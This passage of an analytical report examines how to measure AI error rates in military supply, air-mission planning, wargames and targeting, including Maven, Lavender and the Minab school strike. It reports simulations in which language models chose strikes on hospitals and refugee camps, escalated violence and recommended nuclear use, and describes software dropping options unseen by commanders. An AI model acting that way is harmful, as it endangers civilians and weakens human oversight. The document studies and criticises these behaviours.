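Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see data about the army's own units, rather than software, as the main obstacle. Parcel companies solve similar routing problems every day, although not under fire or off-road. Firing units report their stocks, their consumption and their needs for the next one to three days in a LOGSTAT report, which has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Individual depots and transport companies keep other figures in their own spreadsheets and slides. The Army has a project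 to make the reports digital, faster and less prone to error.

Suppose a battery (a unit of several guns) reports 600 shells at dawn and fires 450 of them by noon. An AI system planning deliveries at noon from the dawn report would list the battery as well stocked and might send the trucks elsewhere. Even with a perfect demand forecast and flawless routing, the battery would still run out. An error rate measured with correct input data would not include this failure. Anyone setting an error limit for such a system would have to test it with reports as late and as wrong as real ones.

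A commander's approval is a weak check here, because the commander sees the same stale number. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may also check less if they believe the system has already cross-checked everything. Today a logistics officer who doubts a report may call the battery. If the new system replaces enough staff, the remaining officers may not have time to call.

### One mistake repeated across a force

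Putting everyone on one shared set of data should remove many small errors, such as outdated copies of a spreadsheet, but one wrong entry or faulty assumption can then affect every unit at once. In the earlier pump example, if 25 brigades each have a forecast with a typical miss of 20 pumps and the misses are independent, one brigade's surplus partly covers another's shortage. A central reserve of about 165 pumps then covers total demand in 95% of months. If all 25 forecasts miss together, the same protection takes about 820 pumps, even though each brigade's error rate is the same.

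War is the most obvious event that could make all the forecasts wrong in the same direction, because the models learn from peacetime flying and wear. Zhang and colleagues could not say whether spares packages based on peacetime data would be adequate in wartime, and they found that AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime records or estimate truly rare failures. An older RAND study questioned projecting wartime demand from peacetime experience. It observed that supply for fighter aircraft worked best when managers on the scene improvised and set aside the standard plans.

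Retraining helps a model adapt during a war, but a squadron that has deployed with the wrong 30-day package can't wait for the next version. Other squadrons that packed according to the same model may be short of the same parts, so borrowing would be little help. For parts with rare, hard-to-predict failures, Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the model so that its forecasts err on the high side. The threshold formula supports this, since a shortage in combat does more harm than a surplus.

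Even correct predictions can use up shared stocks of spare parts. The Air Force chose certain KC-135 tanker components for predictive maintenance because it had enough of them in stock. GAO found that after three years, replacements were no longer available. Each time a prediction prompts a replacement, maintainers take a part from stock before the old one has been overhauled, so a new tool can temporarily raise demand across a fleet. The margin for error was already thin. Schwartz and colleagues cite a recent estimate that the Air Force was $8.9 billion short of what it needed for spares.

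The whole F-35 fighter fleet depended on a flawed logistics system called ALIS. *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul* (Gebhardt, 2026) reports that mechanics had to use manual workarounds for tasks ALIS should have automated, and that its data and usability problems became so severe that the US defence department had it redesigned. Gebhardt works for a company that sells defence software, but the redesign is publicly documented. The workarounds kept the software's faults from stopping maintenance completely, and they were possible only because people still knew how to do the work by hand.

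### Shortages that kill

Some supply errors do damage before anyone can correct them. In November 1942, Hermann Göring assured Hitler that the Luftwaffe could supply the German Sixth Army, encircled at Stalingrad, by air. The aircraft delivered far less than the army needed, and the surviving troops surrendered within three months. At the end of August 1944, the US Third Army ran short of fuel and halted near the Meuse, which gave the retreating Germans time to regroup. Neither failure involved AI, but both show that a supply planning error can do more damage than many targeting errors.

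An undetected fault in an aircraft part can also kill people, though on a smaller scale. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander told GAO that the warning may have saved two lives. If the software had missed the fault, the crew might have died even if the Army had plenty of spare gearboxes. GAO had earlier found that poor maintenance contributed to 49% of serious accidents involving tactical ground vehicles between 2010 and 2019.

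An army can tolerate many false alarms about a gearbox but very few missed failures, so the two kinds of error need separate limits.

Blood is harder to plan for, because a planner can't just order extra. Red cells last only about six weeks in a refrigerator, so much of a large reserve expires, and a surplus at one hospital may leave another short. If a forecast is too low, surgeons run out of blood for patients who may have less than an hour to live. A delivery the next day restores the stock but comes too late for those patients.

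Medical evacuation has almost none of the safeguards that make errors in a pump forecast tolerable. If software sends the only available helicopter to the less urgent of two casualties, the mistake may become apparent only when the other patient dies. Raising or lowering the threshold for sending the helicopter doesn't help, because a patient can die if it is sent unnecessarily or if it isn't sent when needed. A tool that ranks casualties for evacuation therefore needs an error limit closer to those for weapons than to the one for pump forecasts, even though military doctrine classes medical evacuation as logistics.

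## Can the errors of AI in planning and command be measured?

Even after a commander has carried out a plan, it is hard to judge whether the plan was right or wrong, whereas a brigade that orders too few pumps learns of its mistake when it runs out. Pfaff (2026) concludes in *From Reliability to Fit* that armed forces need a different standard for AI in command. Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, has in mind systems such as the Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme.

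### Puzzles and mysteries

The usual standard is reliability, meaning that tests have shown a system to be accurate, robust and repeatable under its expected conditions of use. Pfaff accepts this standard for software that labels enemy vehicles. An operator may be unsure about a label in the moment, but somebody can check it in principle, and developers can retrain a model that makes too many mistakes. Results are a weaker test of plans and forecasts of enemy intent, because the best plan available may still fail and a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation that happened to hold.

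Pfaff borrows the terms "puzzle" and "mystery" from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are now, has a right answer, and more data and computing power often bring one closer to it. A mystery has no objectively correct solution. An example is what the enemy commander will do if he loses those tanks, which he may not know himself.

Armies fight too few comparable battles to judge a planning tool reliably by how often its plans succeed. For example, if one tool's plans succeed 70% of the time and another's 60%, testers would have to try each tool in about 350 such battles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level). The enemy would also adapt long before the testers finished.

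The decision to go to war may have no outcome against which to count AI errors. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) contrasts AI advice on this decision with cryptography. If a cipher fails, the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. But if a government launches a pre-emptive strike because software took troop movements for invasion preparations, it is almost impossible to find out whether the invasion would have come.

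Pfaff locates the problem in outputs about the future, but it seems to matter more whether the same kind of forecast comes up often and whether acting on it changes the result. Planners can check a forecast of next month's pump demand when the month is over. Daily forecasts of whether the enemy's guns will move overnight would build up a useful record within months. But a forecast that the enemy will cross a certain bridge can't be checked if the commander responds by blowing up the bridge.

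### Could a test of fit fail a system?

Pfaff proposes assessing "fit" instead of reliability. Fit means that the people and machines together understand their surroundings well enough to act and adapt. He divides it into three parts. Representational fit concerns whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, with reasonable effort. Inferential fit concerns whether the team's explanations are plausible, coherent and suited to the context. Output and adaptive fit concerns whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the team revises its understanding in response to feedback. Commanders and staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the system was drifting from reality.

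Pfaff gives no scale, no threshold and no method for settling disagreements between assessors, so his test can't yet support a pass or fail decision. Parts of it probably could if they were measured in exercises. The controllers of an exercise know where every unit is, so they can count how many the system's map leaves out. They can also move an enemy brigade and time how long the staff takes to change its plan. An army could set limits for both the number of missing units and the delay.

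Inferential fit is harder to measure, because a plausible explanation can be false, and a competent enemy will try to supply plausible false ones. A fit score also applies only to one staff using one system in one place, so it may no longer apply if half the officers rotate out. As it stands, the test is better suited to deciding when a commander should stop relying on a system than to deciding whether an army should buy it.

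Pfaff also argues against reliability because people pay less attention to systems that rarely fail, but this concerns the user rather than the plan.

### What the Air Force trials measured

Much of a military plan can be checked for errors, even though nobody can say for certain whether the plan will succeed. An experienced planner can tell, for example, whether the aircraft in a raid have enough fuel to reach the target. The US Air Force tested AI on this kind of problem in three trials in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), and in a larger successor, MASH, in May 2026. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during combat.

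| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Recommend actions | Decisions seven times faster with AI | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | AI: 10 options in about 8 seconds; staff: 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy on a par with humans |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | AI: under a minute; staff: about 19 minutes | Best AI tool: 97% usable; staff: 48% |
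| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One team: five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one | No share of usable plans reported |

In the first trial, American and Canadian staff worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. They produced three times as many valid solutions with AI. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the AI run always came second.

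Official accounts of the second trial differ. The Department of Defense's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was about as accurate as humans. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the trial, said that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example, given in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a day of cloud and bad weather. A tired officer could easily miss that problem too, and both accounts can be true if the human plans also had faults.

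One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and according to the department, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations. Developers can fix such a fault, but it also means that the errors were not independent. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of the solutions to each problem would be faulty.

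In the third trial, American, British and Canadian staff competed with AI tools on tasks such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. It does not give the number of plans behind either figure or the criteria for calling a plan viable.

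Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, offered several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The participants had about 20 pages of new material to absorb, and one of them was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written briefings so that its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The comparison also favours the machines, because 97% is the score of the best tool, while 48% describes the human plans in general.

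Even so, these conditions are unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 49 percentage points. The result suggests that good software can already keep track of fuel, ranges and timings better than a staff under pressure. It doesn't show that the plans would have defeated an enemy. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers had to add it by hand, through announcements such as an airfield closure. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns planners against relying too heavily on numbers, which would be easy to do with a figure like 97%.

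Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and the errors were independent, only 67% of plans would be free of errors after all 13 steps. MASH began to test such chains by feeding the output of one company's tool into another's. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way, and he described early results only in terms of speed and the potential for more viable options (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). It would be more useful to measure the share of plans that complete the whole chain without an error.

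An Army brigade that used AI in a large exercise in April 2026 came to a different conclusion about AI planning. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said his staff did not use AI to develop courses of action because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The brigade did use AI to analyse missions and write orders, and issued a warning order in under half an hour. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Bell's staff had adapted general language models to Army doctrine, while the DASH teams wrote tools for one narrow task. But they suggest that a single error rate for "AI planning" would be meaningless.

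Whether errors are noticed also depends on who uses the tool. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that officers in four planning exercises at the US Marine Corps' staff college used a language model mostly early in the process and outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when he had to play a supply planner. That is sensible, because the model can provide knowledge of supply that he lacks, but that lack also makes him the least likely to notice its errors. The college measured quality only by asking the users.

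### Where one error spreads through a day of air missions

The US joint air tasking cycle turns a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. It routinely covers hundreds of targets and takes 72 hours to plan each 24 hours of flying. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose an AI decision support system for the cycle and estimate that it could speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours.

| Hours before flying starts | Work | Possible role for AI |
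|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn guidance into objectives | Not examined |
| 60 to 36 | Develop and rank targets | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons for each target | Gather the information; planners choose |
| 48 to 18 | Assign and schedule aircraft, escorts and tankers | Draft a schedule in minutes |
| 18 to 12 | Write the air tasking order and related documents | Generate them for review |

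Scheduling is one of the steps that AI could speed up most because, like ammunition delivery, it resembles the work of a parcel company. Even with time for review and revision, it might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons, the task on which one tool in DASH 2 scored 70%.

The most dangerous errors are made early in planning. Headquarters now keep the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands often hold different versions. Suppose new intelligence shows that a building on the list is a clinic. One headquarters moves it to the no-strike list, but a planner elsewhere is working from yesterday's copy. Over the next day and a half, the staff assign the clinic a bomb, an aircraft, a tanker and a time. The later documents all agree with one another, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. A single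 shared list would prevent this error, but a mistake in that list would reach every headquarters, as a mistake in shared supply data would.

An error in one entry of a plan can also make other missions fail. Suppose one entry in a plan of 1,000 wrongly assigns six aircraft to a tanker that carries fuel for four. Two aircraft have to turn back. If those two were going to jam the enemy's radars for eight bombers, the bombers turn back as well. Only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, but ten sorties are lost. For a plan like this, the number of missions that fail because of an error is a better measure than the share of entries that are wrong.

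Late changes make checking harder. The target list closes 36 hours before flying starts, because adding a mission means taking aircraft from other missions, which then need replacements. Planners can't work through these consequences in time except in the simplest cases. Software can, but its reviewers can't redo the work in time. They can have a separate program test the new plan against fixed rules: no tanker gives away more fuel than it carries, no aircraft is in two places at once, and no target is on the no-strike list. The tolerable rate for such errors can be close to zero, because catching them takes almost no effort. The program can't check whether the commander has prioritized the right targets.

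### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to study these questions of judgement by giving language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a crisis to manage. They have no set of correct answers to score the models against, so they count other things, such as how often a model makes a choice that the law forbids in all circumstances.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, copies of one model played six invented nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from 30 options. The options included strikes on military targets, on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

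LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The rate per choice is much lower. Each run has 252 choices, since six nations make three choices in each of 14 turns, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4% of all choices. Which figure matters depends on whether a commander would stop the first such strike.

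The models also chose more destructive strikes as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian target a casualty value based on three historical attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average value of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testers who ask a model one question at a time would miss this increase.

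In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides stated an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal. Under pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence.

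Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game against its rivals when there was no time limit, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none without a time limit and 75% with one. Each percentage comes from only four to eight games, so the exact values mean little, but a tester who had left out deadlines would have misjudged both models.

A model's consistency can also be measured without an answer key. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had international relations experts write 151 scenarios on nuclear policy. They varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the answer options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five runs agreed for only 43% of the prompts. If there is a single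 best answer, at least one run has missed it whenever the runs disagree, so disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate. The actual rate could be higher, because a model can give the same bad advice all five times.

The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Averages can be misleading, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most likely of the eight models to recommend no escalation (58% of answers) and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons (1.9%). Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. Payne's games were all in English.

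The newest models in these three studies include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better or worse on these tasks, and armed forces may use versions adapted for military work. The studies therefore give no error rate for the systems that a headquarters would use today. Their methods should stay useful for longer, and Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts for others to use.

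A wargame can show that a model is capable of choosing to bomb a hospital, but not how often it would do so on a real military staff. Half the actions on Drinkall's menu were strikes, which he acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. He also cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames encourage escalation because they hide the human toll of war. The games may therefore account for some of the models' aggression, but probably not all of it. In a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts given the same US–China crisis.

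In most of these games the models also acted as heads of government, with nobody to overrule them, whereas officers can reject the options a planning tool drafts. The most useful result for a buyer is probably the comparison between models under identical conditions. If one model chooses civilian targets in four times as many runs as another, the army should want to know why before it installs the first model.

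### Options the commander never sees

All these measures start from what the software recommends. When a tool produces 300 options for one problem, as in DASH 2, nobody can read them all, so the software usually picks the few that reach the commander. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that the worst errors can happen in this selection.

In automation bias, the commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the computer favours. In the triage trap, the software has already dropped the other targets and shows him only that one, leaving him only to approve it. Suppose a tool considers 300 plans and shows the commander three, all workable. If it dropped a plan that would have achieved the same result without endangering a village, he never learns of that plan, and the tool's count of wrong recommendations is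 still zero.

Talbert saw something similar in an exercise in which he played for the enemy side. His team's AI was watching a hotel's cameras for a particular person, who left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise. The software moved that camera down its list, below others with stronger matches. The team found him and recorded the error only because another sensor suggested that he had left, and an analyst went back through the footage and recognised his walk.

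Commanders have always depended on staffs who discard most options before the briefing. Talbert accepts that the pressures are old, and he blames institutions that reward speed more than he blames software. But a commander can ask his chief planner what the staff rejected and why, whereas he can get this from software only if somebody has designed it to keep a record.

Talbert mainly wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He adds three checks for strikes. The person who finds a target should not also authorise the attack, the analyst should record a judgement before seeing the confidence score, and whoever approves the strike should explain in one sentence why this target qualifies now. He concedes that these checks take time and staff, and that people under pressure may treat them as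 a formality. He would relax some of them for missile defence, where seconds count.

The missing options can be roughly counted. A second staff could work on the same exercise problems without the tool, and judges could compare the staff's preferred plan with the tool's shortlist. If the shortlist lacked that plan in 15 of 100 problems, and the judges thought it better than anything on the list in 6 of those 15, the tool would have left out a better option in at least 6% of the problems. The true figure could be higher, because both the staff and the tool might have missed a still better plan. Besides requiring a second staff, the test depends on the judges agreeing about which plan is better, and they often won't agree when the problem is a mystery.

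## How accurate is AI in targeting, and how certain must an attacker be?

A suggested target, unlike a plan, can usually be judged right or wrong. In principle, someone can find out whether a building is a barracks or a school. Armed forces could therefore measure the accuracy of targeting AI, but they have published very little. The only public figures are an old one for the Maven Smart System, the main American system, and a disputed one for Lavender, an Israeli system.

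### Maven in the targeting cycle

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. The software company Palantir has since developed it into a decision support system that covers most of the targeting process, as Klare describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications on a single map. When an officer selects a target on the map, the software proposes a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack.

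| Step | What Maven contributes | Example of a possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find and rank targets | Combines sensor data, then lists and ranks possible targets | A clinic appears on the list as a barracks |
| Match weapons and units | Proposes a munition and the best-placed unit | The bomb is too large for the street |
| Plan the attack | Drafts a course of action | The aircraft approach over an air defence battery |
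| Assess the result | Reviews damage reports and produces a new list | A destroyed launcher stays on the list |

The published accuracy figure covers only object recognition, which is one part of the top row. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from the department's own data. Bloomberg published them in 2024, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeated them.

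The figures are now dated, because developers have had more than two years to retrain the models and the system has changed in other ways. In late 2024 it gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which let users ask for lists of, for example, missile batteries ranked by importance. The department has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI. The department does not seem to have published a newer comparison with human analysts. Even in 2024, the figures did not show how many errors were false positives, which matter most to the people on the ground.

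Staffing figures are much better known than accuracy figures. In 2022, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, that the system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and that every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. This is evidence that officers find Maven useful and fast, but it doesn't show how accurate the system is. If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 did, each is responsible for a hundred times as many, and the share of wrong targets could have gone up or down.

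A label that is only 60% likely to be correct can still be useful, because an attacker can check it against other evidence before striking. Suppose a drone's camera gives a 60% chance that an object is a missile launcher. A second sensor confirms 90% of real launchers and wrongly confirms 10% of other objects. If it confirms this one, the chance rises to 93%, and confirmation from a third sensor of the same quality would raise it to about 99%. A targeting staff can therefore reach high certainty with mediocre software, but only if the three sources make their mistakes independently. If three analysts all identify a building using the same old database, for example, the second and third confirmations add nothing.

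### Speed and volume in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that the declaration is authentic. It was filed in a Mississippi lawsuit against Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and concerned the use of xAI's model Grok, according to Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions* (2026). By the White House's count, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

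Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, though each check could have taken longer, since many people work in parallel and a staff can prepare target files long before a war. Even a small error rate would produce many mistakes at this scale. If 1% of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong thing, that is 130 strikes, and at 0.1% it is still 13. Stanley's number counts the targets the munitions went to and doesn't measure how many were the right ones.

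Accuracy may also have fallen during the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In the earlier example of a detector scanning 10,000 objects, 32% of its alarms were right when 100 of the objects were targets. Once strikes have destroyed 90 of those targets, fewer than 5% of the same software's alarms are right. A commander therefore has reason to demand stronger evidence later in a war, even from a system that was satisfactory at the start.

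### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Officials, nearly all of them anonymous, have since given journalists information that points mainly to causes other than AI, which many people had immediately blamed.

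The school stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of the base until it was fenced off and converted more than a decade ago. An official told the Associated Press that one US analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the finding was not shared widely enough between agencies, and the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

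Databases used for targeting carried general alerts that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war, according to sources quoted by Cohen in the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays that the alerts were part of the department's target-development platform and called for officers to verify the old intelligence again.

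| Where it went wrong | Kind of error | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target file still treated the school as part of the base | Data | Several news organisations, citing officials |
| An analyst's correct finding did not reach target developers | Human and organisational | One official, to Associated Press |
| Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence | Human | Several sources, to CNN |
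| AI put the building on the list or ranked it highly | AI, working from bad data | Accounts conflict |

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the school strike in the last row, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same from its own sources. A US Army officer who works with AI, writing in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), also thinks old data is the more likely cause, and adds that people had validated the strike with satellite imagery. But Klare writes that the site ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, and O'Connor cites media reports of over-reliance on AI. As of 26 November, the department had not released its findings. President Trump has said he doesn't think the missile was American, though he later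 conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause.

AI probably did not originate the error in Minab. The accounts of stale data and bypassed alerts are specific and consistent with each other. The claim of over-reliance on AI is vaguer, and no published account identifies anything the software did that a clerk with the same file would not have done. A similar error occurred without Maven in 1999, when NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for it in their databases.

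It may still have contributed, by making it possible to attack so many places so soon. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He also said that armed forces seldom ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm. At Minab, such a feature might have compared the target file with recent images and flagged the painted wall and playground at the supposed naval building.

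Testing the model alone would miss this kind of error, as it would with stale ammunition reports. A department could also test the data, for example by drawing 300 entries at random from its target database, checking each against fresh intelligence, and counting how many are out of date.

The same method would work after the strikes, but the US military seems to be moving away from such reviews. Its standard damage assessment has three stages, and in the third, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that as of early July nobody had ordered that stage for Minab, an omission they called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that the separate independent investigation was meant to replace it. Either way, without such reviews for a sample of ordinary strikes, nobody can calculate an error rate for the campaign,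 and the mistakes that journalists find give only a minimum count.

### The disputed error rate of Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that, according to press reports, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The reports come from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the system had at one point listed about 37,000 people. They also said that the army approved its wide use after checking several hundred names by hand and finding that about 90% belonged to Hamas or a similar group. The often-repeated 10% error rate comes from this check.

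The Israeli army confirms that Lavender exists but denies this account. It describes the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources but does not replace them, and it called the published figures "baseless in fact", according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site. No outsider has seen the check or the list, so the figure remains an allegation.

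Even if the officers are right, the 10% error rate is only an estimate. A sample of 300 names with 30 mistakes would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 14%. The figure is also an average. People near the top of the ranking were presumably much more likely to be militants than people near the bottom, so the error rate could have been far higher among the last few thousand names. Membership of Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, does not by itself make someone a lawful target. A clerk in a Hamas ministry is a civilian, but the check as described would have counted him as a correct result.

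The Cove's article argues, correctly, that the need for a clear approval procedure is the same whether the error rate was 10% or 1%, and whether the list held 37,000 names or 3,700. But an officer deciding how much further checking a name needs would also want to know the error rate. At 10%, a list of 37,000 names would wrongly include 3,700 people, compared with 370 at 1%.

### What the law requires of an attacker

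The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but most of its rules on attacks bind them as customary law. States disagree about some details of those rules.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

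Whether an object is military by nature or by use matters a good deal for AI. A camera can recognise a tank, which is military by nature, but a school that soldiers have turned into a headquarters is a military objective only because of its use, which may not be visible from above. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, notes that armed forces have so far deployed autonomous weapons mainly against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects this to change. When it does, accuracy figures from tests on tanks and launchers will be weak evidence of how well the same systems judge a building's use.

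If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools. The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The US Department of Defense long disputed that customary law contained any such presumption. Since 2023, its law of war manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

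To resolve doubt about a target, those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian factors. A ship's crew with a missile 20 seconds away can feasibly do very little. The planners of the Minab strike had more time, because the target was a building and their own side chose the day the war began. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed alerts to save time, it is hard to argue that checking again was infeasible.

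Proportionality applies even when the target is certainly military. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Doubt about the target's identity raises the expected harm and lowers the expected advantage. Suppose a strike is expected to kill a suspected militant and three civilian bystanders. If there is a 50% chance that the suspect is a civilian, the expected number of civilian deaths rises from 3 to 3.5 and the expected military advantage halves.

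Lawyers judge all these decisions by the standard of the reasonable commander. They ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have made the same decision. A commander can therefore be wrong and still have acted lawfully, but hitting a military target by luck doesn't excuse a reckless attack.

None of these rules sets a minimum percentage of certainty, and no treaty or court ruling does either. An AI system's accuracy still matters, because a reasonable commander would take it into account. Someone who knew that a system's score fell below 30% in bad weather could not reasonably trust a label made in a dust storm as much as one made on a clear day. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that it is still unsettled how far users may rely on AI output to meet their legal duties. It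 sees a particular danger that people will over-rely on decision support systems and passively approve what the software recommends.

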